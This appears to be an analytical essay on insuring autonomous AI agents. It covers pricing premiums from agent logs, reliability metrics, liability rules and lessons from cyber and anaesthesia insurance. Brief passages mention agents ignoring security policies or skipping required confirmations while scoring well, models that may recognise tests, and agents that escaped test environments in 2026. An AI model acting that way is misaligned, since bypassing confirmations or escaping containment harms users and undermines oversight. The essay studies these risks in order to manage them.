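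A successful run can also include a costly step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well on outcomes while ignoring a security policy or skipping a required user confirmation. An insurer that looked only at the score would charge a low premium to cover such an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

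Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve better measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles faults and reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They keep the harm score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well.

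The most useful of these measures for the refund agent is whether its confidence drops on the tasks it gets wrong. If it does, the shop can send the clerk the refunds with the lowest confidence, and checking 5% of refunds may be enough. Rabanser and colleagues identify this ability and consistency as the areas that most need research. Until this ability improves, a shop would do better to choose refunds for the clerk by size than by the agent's confidence.

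### How quickly a test result goes out of date

According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and companies would presumably give their agents longer and more valuable jobs. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the tests every quarter or so, as AIUC already requires.

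A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. Part of the variation came from changes to the model's standing instructions, and part may have come from changes in what users asked for. Both happen in ordinary businesses. For example, a shop may rewrite its agent's instructions before a holiday sale, just as fraudulent refund requests increase.

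More frequent tests won't help if the insurer never hears about the change. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* suggests two policy terms. A major model upgrade would require the insurer to reassess the risk or revise the premium. The customer would also have to disclose the agent's tasks, level of autonomy and transaction limits, and could lose cover for moving the agent into riskier work without the insurer's agreement. If terms like these covered every cut in supervision, the shop that dropped its clerk in March could no longer keep January's price. Neither term measures autonomy precisely, but both would be easier to enforce than a forecast of error rates.

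### Pricing each task from its log

An insurer that could read an agent's log would see what the agent did and depend less on forecasts. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Binyan Xu and three colleagues price each monitored task separately, using the agent's log and the customer's circumstances. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank, so a price based on the model alone will be wrong for almost every customer.

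The program sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, paying or deleting. It scores the action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. The score for how hard the action would be to undo multiplies all the others. That score is zero for reading a file, so reading adds nothing to the price however many files the agent reads. It is 0.90 for a completed payment and 1.00 for a permanent deletion.

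The program combines the action scores into one score for the task, with extra weight on the riskiest fifth of the actions, and converts that score into a probability of failure. It then uses the value of the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit to estimate the claim. Each step follows written rules that a customer or a claims adjuster could check.

In one example, a coding agent repairs a company's date-handling software and then runs a bulk update on its live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The repair scores 0.081 and the live update 0.621, which raises the estimated chance of failure from about 6% to 23%. With $29,200 at stake, the premium for the task is $12,324. A sensible company would instead have an engineer review the update first, which Xu and colleagues estimate would cost $80.

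They therefore use the same estimate to decide when to interrupt the agent, intervening when the expected saving in claims at least covers the extra cost. In the refund example, the average unsupervised refund carries an expected loss of 40 cents. Approval saves 30 cents of that and costs $4, so the clerk should not review it. But if nearly all the risk lies in 5% of refunds, each of those carries an expected loss of about $8. Approval then saves about $6 for $4, so the clerk should review them.

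### What the results show about prices and controls

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for every customer was off from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the price based on logs was off by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. As the low-risk customers left, the flat price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest ones.

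The $569 figure depends heavily on how Xu's team built the simulation. They gave each task a true chance of failure and then generated the log from it, with some random noise, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 logs from real coding agents, the same score only weakly predicted whether the agent would fail. Its AUC was 0.637, which means it would rank a random failed task as riskier than a random successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions reached only 0.676, and the team preferred their own score because people can see how it works.

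The score may be even less useful for an agent that handles refunds. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, the relationship could reverse, because an agent that took few actions had sometimes failed after a policy blocked it from acting. The team says insurers must adjust the score for each type of work, which would require a set of tasks with known outcomes.

Xu and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 real coding logs and measured tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Their most important result is that better pricing did not change it, because a premium only determines who pays for a loss. Interrupting the agent under the rule above cut tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100, and required a review of 18.8% of tasks. A simple list of dangerous tools would have sent 25.7% of tasks to review and left a tail loss of about $5,000. A panel of AI reviewers did as well as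 the rule but sent 51.3% of tasks to review.

The actions in those 1,000 logs were real, but the team based the dollar losses and the benefit of a review on its own assumptions. If reviewers caught fewer mistakes than assumed, the 72% would shrink. An expert checked 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295 unchanged. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the labels were already filled in and the expert found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing for only 54% of them and partly convincing for the rest. The team says the results are good for comparing policies but not for setting actual rates.

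An accurate premium could still prevent losses if it led the shop to keep its clerk, but a rule that stops the payment works even if nobody in the company has read the policy. Insurers that want fewer losses would therefore do better to require the control, or build it into the product as Harbor does, and use the price to decide how strict it should be.

Accurate pricing might increase the total risk by making agents more attractive. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market of 300 firms, each played by a language model. They took the risk of losses from 68,058 tasks that a real agent carried out in a test environment. When firms could buy insurance, 84% used AI after 300 simulated days, compared with 75% when they couldn't, and fewer went bankrupt. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms would have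 supervised their agents less. But it suggests that insurance could increase the use of AI even if each firm remained as careful as before.

Xu and colleagues would not insure every agent. They think an insurer can learn to price only agents with a defined role, meaning fixed kinds of task and limited permissions. Their mathematical argument gives an approximate number of past tasks, n, that an insurer needs before prices based on logs reliably beat a flat price:

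n ≈ B⁴R⁴d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, d is the number of features needed to describe a task, R is a bound on the size of those features, and Δ measures how much an insurer can learn from the logs about differences in claims. If doubling the kinds of task an agent may do also doubles d, the insurer needs twice as many past tasks. If the largest possible claim doubles and nothing else changes, it needs 16 times as many. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict their agents even without a discount, because an insurer may be able to soundly price a refund agent with a $500 cap long before it can price one with access to the whole bank account.

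### Pricing by use, by action and by agency

Basing premiums on use would be simpler, since the companies that supply AI models already know how many requests each customer sends. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get these counts from the suppliers. The counts would distinguish heavy users from light ones, but not the two shops from each other, because an agent sends about as many requests to draft a refund as to pay one.

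Some of the other data on their list would work better, such as how often an agent moves money or changes outside systems, and whether the points at which a person should step in are working as designed. An insurer could then charge for each payment the agent made without approval. In the refund example, that would be about 69 cents per refund, and a shop that sent its riskiest 5% to a clerk should pay much less per refund on the rest. A flat 69 cents on every refund made without approval would save that shop only $3,400, so the rate would also have to depend on the size or type of payment. The model supplier may not see approvals made in the shop's own software, so the shop might have to share its records.

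Xu and colleagues also tested a form of usage-based pricing, with separate prices for each type of customer and task. It improved on a flat price in the simulation, but it had no basis for pricing a new type of customer. On real logs from customer-support firms it had not seen, its average error was $2,322, the same as for the flat price, while pricing from the log reduced the error to $154.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a system that prices each action before it happens. The agent has no direct access to the database. It proposes a change, and the system quotes a price and commits the cover before the change goes through. In a pilot, three language models worked under the same contract on jobs such as removing a database table that appeared to be unused. The models exposed the insurer to different amounts of risk even though their permissions were identical, so the choice of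 model affected the underwriting. This fits with Xu's argument, since a model can matter when everything else is equal and still be a bad basis for the whole price. Pricing every action would also let the price change between renewals, so a shop that removed its clerk would pay more on the next refund. The pilot used only two tasks and was not meant to rank the models by safety.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring the agent itself. It divides agency into how rigidly an agent sticks to its preferences, how readily it proceeds without asking a person, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. The paper proposes estimating each from the model's internal activity, using simple statistical detectors trained on examples, and adjusting each up or down. Insurers could then charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive work,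 unless the company added safeguards.

A model's internal activity might be harder to disguise than its answers, which matters if models can recognise a test. But the proposal is untested, and the measurements require access to the model's internals. A shop that rents a model from a large developer has no such access, so the developer would have to supply the score or pay the premium itself.

The scores also leave out permissions. An agent that reliably asks a person before proceeding provides some of the protection of a clerk's approval, so an insurer could reasonably charge less to cover it. But the cost of a mistake depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. A cautious model that can send $1 million is a larger risk to the insurer than a stubborn, independent one that can only draft emails.

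## Whether a public failure changes premiums, and whether premiums change delegation

An insurer that could price an agent's permissions exactly would still need a reason to do so, and the company would have to respond to the price. Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an agent pay its clients' suppliers without approval. After an update, the agent sends $600,000 to out-of-date bank accounts, and a newspaper runs the story. The banks recover $420,000 and the clients lose the other $180,000. For this failure to make other companies more cautious through their insurance, seven things have to happen:

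1. Someone notices the loss and has to bear it.
2. That person makes a claim or sues.
3. The insurer records the claim as an AI loss.
4. Other insurers learn what happened and what it cost.
5. They change their prices at renewal.
6. The change is larger for companies whose agents pay without approval.
7. The person who sets the agent's permissions feels the difference.

If each step happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about one failure in five would get through all seven.

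### From the failure to a recorded claim

Many failures never affect premiums because nobody notices them. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results. The bookkeeping firm might not learn of an error until suppliers ask for their money weeks later.

A firm that discovers an agent's error may still have nothing to claim. A $40,000 loss would fall within a $50,000 deductible, and the insurer might never hear of it. The Air Canada and Replit failures made headlines but involved much smaller sums, which would not appear in an insurer's claims data.

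With $180,000 at stake, the firm would probably file a claim. It might also blame the agent's developer, who could reply that the firm had set the agent up badly or given it too much access. Rosanes describes this kind of argument as likely in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Trout and colleagues note that many cases settle out of court and that lawsuits often take months or years to resolve. After a confidential settlement, the firm's insurer knows what the failure cost, but other insurers do not.

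The insurer then has to recognise that an agent caused the loss. Trout and colleagues, citing the broker Aon, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover as of March 2026. That estimate can only be rough, since few insurers record which customers use agents. Both Aon and AIUC could also gain if companies bought separate AI cover. Whatever the exact share, a claims handler working under an ordinary errors and omissions policy might file the bookkeeping firm's loss as a payment error, which would make it look like a clerk's mistake.

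Insurers recognise some of these losses. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Because the survey counted professionals rather than claims, it can't show how many losses the other four in five missed.

Rosanes also reports research by Willis, another broker, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from wording that didn't mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Willis looked at only one kind of policy, which may explain why its finding seems to conflict with Aon's estimate. Explicit cover would make the insurer more likely to record the bookkeeping firm's failure, because someone would have to decide whether the loss fell under the AI clause. Under an absolute exclusion, the insurer would pay nothing,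 so the failure would not enter its records.

### From one insurer's claim to other companies' renewals

An exemption from US antitrust law lets insurers share claims data. Many prefer not to, because an insurer that knows what a new kind of loss costs can price it better than its rivals can. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will fade within months as agents change, so insurers would do better to pool their data. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but each insurer would still prefer to see the others' data without sharing its own. Public databases are no substitute, because they rarely if ever include exact dollar costs.

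According to Trout and colleagues, a claim can also take a year or more to influence underwriting and prices. By then the agent that failed may be long out of date.

A company's use of its agents can also change within a single policy year. AIUC has anecdotal evidence from its partners that AI use jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production. The bookkeeping firm could buy its policy during a pilot with three clients, then a month later give the agent all 200 clients, with renewal most of a year away.

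Even an insurer with good data might hesitate to act on it. If it charged more for agents that pay without approval, or refused to cover them, the bookkeeping firm could move to an insurer that did neither. Trout and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when insurers have plenty of money and compete for customers. Antitrust law also stops competing insurers from agreeing on minimum requirements. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, and bodies such as the Council of Lloyd's to press for common minimum controls. This could work without a formal rule, because an insurer that can't buy reinsurance has to sell less insurance.

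Underwriters may also see no problem to correct. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of the Lloyd's market in which nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one company in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues treat the gap as a warning, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the Lloyd's question concerned AI in general, and a company might manage most of its AI well while neglecting its agents. Underwriters may also have turned away the worst companies, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. On the other hand, the companies in Deloitte's survey were rating themselves and probably did not understate how well they govern their agents.

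A public failure can also affect insurers even if nobody files a claim. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 caused no reported damage, but they helped prompt insurers to review their cyber policies. According to Insurance Journal, the open questions include whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker under a policy's definitions, and who is liable for what it does. Insurers can address these questions by changing a policy's wording after a news story, but to charge more for autonomy they need to know how autonomous each customer's agents are. Public failures are therefore likely to change what policies cover before they change what careful and careless companies pay.

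### From the price to the permission

*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported in November that the broker Lockton had warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. Lockton described this as a possibility, which suggests that such pricing was not yet normal.

If insurers did charge more, the increase would have to reach the person who decides what the agent may do without approval. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's premium rises by $15,000 because its agent makes payments without approval. The finance director pays the increase from a central insurance budget, so the head of payments, who saved $60,000 in wages by dropping the approval step, never sees the bill. Even a finance director who traced the increase to the agent might change nothing, because the firm is still $45,000 ahead.

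If the premium rose by $70,000, the firm would be better off restoring the step, but it would only notice if someone compared the two figures. An insurer could help by quoting the premium with and without the step at renewal, and the firm could charge the premium to the department whose agent caused the increase. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information an underwriter can gather is who in the company manages AI risk, how well they understand it and what powers they have. If the risk manager can't change the agent's permissions, they will probably respond to a higher premium by complaining to the broker, and the agent will keep the same autonomy.

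### Why a premium needs liability behind it

A liability premium reflects the claims an insurer expects to pay, which can be much less than the harm the customer causes. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent causes $100,000 of expected harm to other people each year, and a reviewer costing $30,000 would prevent $60,000 of it. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, the reviewer would cut expected claims by $60,000, and an accurate premium would fall by more than the reviewer costs. But if victims recover only 20% of their losses, the reviewer cuts expected claims by only $12,000, so the firm doesn't hire one even though its premium is accurate.

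Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, note that in many industries liability rules create the demand for insurance. Making insurance compulsory doesn't remove this dependence on liability. Weil and Arnold argue that if gaps in the law, exemptions or weak enforcement let companies avoid paying for harm, compulsory policies "would cease to accurately track risk". Insurance for a company's own losses depends less on liability, because a deleted database costs its owner money whether or not anyone sues. Even before courts settle who is liable for agents' errors, an insurer could therefore base premiums on an agent's power to delete its owner's files.

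Lawsuits over AI are becoming more common, but it is hard to tell how fast. Trout and colleagues write that American consumers filed about 800 in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Yet AIUC found only 173 cases involving generative AI or similar systems from 2023 to 2025 in a litigation database kept by George Washington University. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an AI case, and neither shows how many plaintiffs won.

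How much delegation affects premiums also depends on the type of liability. Under negligence law, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the errors that remain, so letting its agent make twice as many payments adds little to its expected claims. Under strict liability, it owes damages for those errors too, so its premium should rise with the number of payments. Employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents, and they favour strict liability for some AI harms.

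The law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, posted by Robinette, he argues that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If companies also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for coverage twice, the second time through higher prices, and the extra safety may not be worth the added expense. This objection is serious where AI injures people, but weaker for the bookkeeping firm's clients, who probably have no policy that pays when someone else's agent loses their money.

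Some proposals would weaken the link between harm and premium by protecting companies that pass an audit. In one, governments would license private verifiers, and a company whose product passed would gain a legal presumption in its favour. Weil and Arnold warn that exempting companies in return for light measures, such as transparency and outside checks, would greatly reduce their incentive to do anything the rules don't require. For example, human approval is optional in AIUC-1, so if the certificate alone protected the bookkeeping firm from lawsuits, the firm would lose a strong reason to keep an approver, and its liability insurer would have no reason to ask for one. Trout and colleagues also oppose blanket immunity for certified companies, although it would bring customers to AIUC.

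### Whether cover encourages more delegation

Sellers of this insurance do not present it mainly as a restraint. Trout and colleagues call insurance "the great enabler", citing marine insurance, which let smaller merchants join ocean trade, and aviation, where aircraft owners won't lease to airlines that lack adequate cover. In these cases insurance led people to do more of something risky, and Trout and colleagues hope it will do the same for AI agents.

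Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90% wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues say it is "no coincidence" that so many want cover when so many have slowed down. But these were separate surveys, and neither was limited to agents. The leaders who slowed down also did not say that insurance would have changed their minds, and they might have been waiting for better models.

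If Trout and colleagues are right, fear of errors already limits autonomy in most companies, even without insurance. A company that buys insurance to ease that fear takes on a premium and some conditions instead. This is an improvement if the fear was exaggerated. But if the premium doesn't depend on what the company's agents are permitted to do, the company has given up a crude restraint and may have nothing in its place.

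AIUC has also estimated that US output in ten years could be about $200 billion lower if insurers do not support AI adoption. It took an International Monetary Fund forecast and changed one input, a score for how prepared a country is for AI, by amounts it chose itself. The calculation assumes that insurance speeds up adoption, so it is not evidence that insurance has that effect.

Insurance conditions could make each task safer while total harm grows. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets ten wrong. To get insured, the firm adds checks that halve the error rate. The firm then trusts the agent with 30,000 payments a month, and the agent gets 15 wrong. That may still be an improvement if clerks would have made more than 15 mistakes with the same payments, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped insurance would limit what agents do alone.

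How much delegation would increase is uncertain. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated market, more firms used AI when they could buy insurance, but a fall of about 11% in losses per firm would have cancelled out the increase. The simulation measured only whether firms used AI, not how much they let it do.

### What incident and usage figures can show

AIUC has compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. Its incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, computing volume, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew about 100% a year, while usage grew about 350% a year.

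| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Change in incidents per unit of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indexes, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19.3 times | Down about 80% |
| News-reported incidents against business spending on AI models, 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | Down about 91% |
| Lawsuits against business spending on AI models, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | Down about 88% |
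| OpenAI's moderation figures against ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | Down about 12% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that AI use became much safer per task while incidents almost quadrupled. The same thing happened to the bookkeeping firm's agent on a smaller scale. Insurance can't have contributed much to the improvement, because hardly any company held affirmative AI cover in those years. AIUC attributes it to better technology and to users learning where the technology works.

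The estimate has serious weaknesses, which AIUC acknowledges. It covers only three yearly figures, and some 2023 data is missing. The incident index counts both lawsuits over alleged harm and accounts that companies banned before any harm occurred. News coverage of each incident may also decline as AI becomes routine, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. AIUC suspects this underreporting is substantial.

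When AIUC removed one or two data sources at a time, incidents per unit of usage still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both news reports and lawsuits, and AIUC attributes it to gaps in the 2023 data. The table's last row, which compares OpenAI's incidents with its own usage, shows by far the smallest fall. OpenAI may have got better at finding violations, which would make the fall look smaller than it was. The large falls still depend heavily on the assumption that journalists and plaintiffs report failures at a steady rate.

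The figures are even less informative about agents, because most of the usage data come from consumers and companies have good reason to hide their own failures. The index also gives a misquoted refund policy the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, as lawsuits shift from false information to wrongful death. If so, an insurer could receive fewer claims per task and still pay out more.

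### Companies and failures that insurers never see

Premiums can't influence people who don't buy insurance. Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent on a $25 monthly plan, and underwriters are unlikely to assess everyone who does that. Trout and colleagues describe the AI policies now on sale as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, which makes them a poor fit for small firms. Large companies may choose to bear their own losses, but then they keep their full incentive to avoid them. The greater problem is individual developers and small businesses with little to lose. Weil and colleagues suggest that compulsory AI insurance could guarantee victims some compensation, as car insurance does. It would be harder to enforce, though, because police can check a car's insurance at the roadside, while nobody checks whether a developer who gives an agent a password is insured.

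Companies that do buy cover may want it mainly to win customers. Trout and colleagues say that insurability becomes "a mark of confidence", and that insurance could help give companies that use AI a credible reason to trust those that sell it. Other AI assurance does look weak. By some estimates, the UK has more than 500 firms offering it, and few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. An insurer's certificate should be more reliable because the insurer pays for its mistakes. But a buyer that trusts the certificate may remove its own checks. If the bookkeeping firm dropped its approver because the agent's vendor was certified and insured, the certificate would have increased the agent's autonomy.

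Near misses warn a company about problems before they cause a loss, but insurers hardly ever hear about them. If the bookkeeping firm's bank had blocked the $600,000, nobody would have lost money or filed a claim. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputation. They recommend that underwriters ask whether a company has a procedure for reporting near misses internally. That could backfire, because a company that keeps an honest list of 40 near misses may look worse than one that keeps no list. To avoid this, an insurer would have to reward companies for keeping a list and judge them by what they changed afterwards.

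Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a modest loss that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Insurers that covered those damages would have to assess how close their customers had come to disaster. But someone would still have to suffer a loss and sue, so a mistaken payment that the bank blocked would not lead to punitive damages.

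### What data would show a lasting effect

The most direct evidence would be agents' permission settings before and after each renewal. For the bookkeeping firm, a researcher would want to know the largest payment the agent can make alone, the share of large payments that a person reviews, and how often that person rejects one. The rejection rate matters because a firm could satisfy its insurer with a reviewer who approves everything.

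Suppose a person approves 20% of the firm's large payments before the failure, 60% a month after it and 25% six months after it. That would be the usual pattern of alarm followed by relaxation. If the share instead rose to 50% after an insurance renewal that charged for unsupervised payments, and was still 50% a year later, the premium would probably be the reason.

Comparing companies that renew on different dates would give better evidence than one firm's figures, since a single firm might have restored the approver for some other reason, or might sensibly relax its checks as the agent improved. If a major failure becomes public in March, companies that renew in April face new prices almost at once, while those that renewed in February have ten or eleven months to wait. Both groups read the same news and can buy the same improved models. If the April group tightened its permissions more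 and kept them tighter until the others renewed, the difference would probably be due to insurance.

Much of the necessary data could come from the usage records that Trout and colleagues want model suppliers and cloud companies to share with insurers. Besides payments, the records could show whether a customer has turned off the supplier's content filter, and whether an agent first used for customer support now gives financial advice. Trout and colleagues expect these data-sharing partnerships only later in the market's development, after a period of frequent audits.

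Trout and colleagues also want regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums paid and the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums). Those figures would show whether the market was growing and whether insurers were making money from it, but not whether the bookkeeping firm's agent still pays suppliers on its own.

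## What insurers achieved in cyber, medicine, fire and motor risks

AI insurance is too new to show whether premiums can change what companies let their agents do, so sceptics cite cyber insurance instead, while supporters cite anaesthesia, electrical fires and cars. The fullest account of those successes comes from Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers and brokers. Accidents became rarer in all three areas, but insurers may deserve only part of the credit.

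### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, since it also covers fast-changing software and many of the same companies sell it. Insurers have offered it since the mid-to-late 1990s. Their early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those breaches, which gave insurers some figures to work from. Most premiums depended on a firm's revenue or industry, not on its answers to insurers' questionnaires, so a firm that protected its staff's logins paid about as much as a firm of the same size that did not.

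Insurers also learned little from the claims they paid about which safeguards would have prevented the losses. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this was because the lawyers overseeing investigations sometimes didn't want a record of the victim's safeguards.

For years this did insurers little harm. In 2017 the malware attacks WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world, costing insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced large attacks well. But some of the largest NotPetya claims fell on other policies, such as the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim on its property insurance. If the losses fall under silent cover, a very public failure can therefore cost insurers billions and leave the most relevant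 premium almost unchanged.

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers did not foresee the surge in these claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. A market-wide increase like this gives a firm a reason to buy less cover, but no new reason to protect its logins.

### The demand for multi-factor authentication

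Insurers had more influence when they made safeguards a condition of cover. The best-known example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that underwriters have tightened their requirements in recent years. Brokers and insurers now widely see multi-factor authentication as essential for cover, along with software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Some insurers also reward these controls and good backups with the discounts of up to 25% that Trout and colleagues cite.

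As with AIUC's certificate, a condition of coverage can change a firm's behavior when a discount would not, if the firm's customers insist on insurance. Many firms have no such customers. CIO Dive cites estimates that only about 20% of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber insurance, so insurers' conditions don't reach the rest.

Surveys suggest that insurers' conditions lead companies to spend more on security. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite one in which 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, 76% increased their security spending in order to apply. Companies that sell security products ran both surveys, and many of the buyers might have spent the money anyway while ransomware was in the news. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers,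 published the report, and Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors. Even so, Pain and Romanosky conclude that insurers have not yet improved security as much as they could. Most insurers still see little of what happens inside a customer's systems. Customers often ignore the prevention services that come with a policy, partly because they fear that anything they reveal will raise their premium.

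The value of the safeguard itself is also uncertain. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, estimated in hindsight that simple measures such as multi-factor authentication could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. The broker Marsh found a more modest effect when it compared companies, though for a smaller improvement in security. Firms using the kind of multi-factor authentication that best resists fake login pages were 9% less likely to suffer a cyber event than firms using weaker kinds.

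Insurers also acted late. Trout and colleagues think that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum controls sooner, insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication earlier and limited the surge in ransomware. The safeguard was already familiar, but insurers feared losing customers to less demanding rivals and didn't insist on it until they had suffered heavy losses.

Premiums have since stopped rising. NAIC (2025), a report from the association of American state insurance regulators, found that cyber rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarterly fall after seven years of increases. Companies were still investing in security controls at the time, which suggests that better security practices have outlasted the steepest premium increases. Pain and Romanosky show that security budgets have kept growing in recent years, though more slowly.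 However, budget figures don't show whether a company still applies its login rules to every account.

### Whether insured companies became safer

Higher spending matters only if it reduces losses. Part of Trout and colleagues' evidence that it does comes from the loss ratios of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the US. The best quarter of these groups had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues infer that the best insurers were choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and giving useful advice.

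However, the best quarter of insurers in any ranking will beat the average even if they differ only by luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied at random, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 22 points. The best five would average about 27 points below the mean and 53 points below the worst five, which is the gap recorded in 2019. A year of unusually large claims would widen the gap even if the insurers were equally skilled. It would be stronger evidence of skill if the same insurers ranked near the top year after year.

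Even if an insurer's low loss ratio reflected skill, it would not prove that insurance makes companies more careful, because the insurer can also lower the ratio by charging more or by turning away risky companies, which remain just as risky without insurance.

The second piece of evidence is a comparison of two German figures in Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), though Trout and colleagues cite it as a survey of businesses. Insurance industry figures show that insured companies' losses grew by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime on Germany grew by 250%. Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, attributes the difference to better prevention among its customers and the help insurers give after an attack.

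The two figures may not measure the same thing. If the insurers' figure counts what they paid, policy limits would hold it down. If a company with a $1 million limit had its loss grow from $800,000 to $2.8 million, its loss would have risen by the full 250%, but its insurer's payment by only 25%. Estimates of the national cost may also include stolen trade secrets and other harm that policies rarely cover. The gap is large enough that insured companies may well have done better, but the comparison can't show that insurance was the reason.

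The nearest thing to a controlled test is *MythBusters*, by the broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen. It uses more than ten years of records from Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion, some of which never bought cyber insurance. The researchers grouped companies whose ransomware risk had followed a similar path before any of them bought a policy, then compared buyers with non-buyers afterwards, adjusting for year, revenue, number of employees, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance raised the risk of an attack, though the study's title makes the stronger claim that it "Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack".

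Marsh presents this as good news, because some companies feared that criminals would target the insured. But if insurers' conditions had greatly improved security, attacks on buyers should have become noticeably less common. The result fits the sceptics' view that insurers mostly restore the care that insurance removes, but it would look the same if insurance had no effect on care. The study may also miss some improvement, because companies without cyber insurance have less reason to tell their broker about an attack, so attacks on them may be undercounted. It also measures only how often attacks happen, and insured companies might recover from them more cheaply.

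Other research is mixed. Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) finds that large companies with standalone cyber policies experience fewer breaches. But insurers reject badly protected applicants, so insured companies would have fewer breaches even if none changed its behaviour after buying a policy. Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, used independent security scores to study how managers of listed companies prepare for attacks. Some strengthened their defences, others bought insurance or built up cash, and some did several of these. So at least some companies may use insurance as a substitute for security. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, links this moral hazard to the fact that insurers can't directly observe what a customer spends on security.

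Cyber insurers help most clearly after an attack. Pain and Romanosky report that about 52% of claim costs go to lawyers, forensic investigators and other specialists, whom insurers have often arranged in advance at lower rates. A small firm with no security staff could hardly assemble that help in a day. A similar service would suit AI agents, because the cost of a faulty agent often depends on how long it keeps running. The service would limit the damage, but it would give the company no reason to restrict the agent beforehand.

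### Anaesthesia

In the 1970s, American anaesthetists were paying rising premiums for malpractice insurance, which covers claims by injured patients. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential files on finished claims and looks for patterns. A single doctor would have seen too few deaths to find these patterns. At the 1970s death rate of about 1 in 10,000, an anaesthetist who treated 1,000 patients a year would have seen about one death in ten years.

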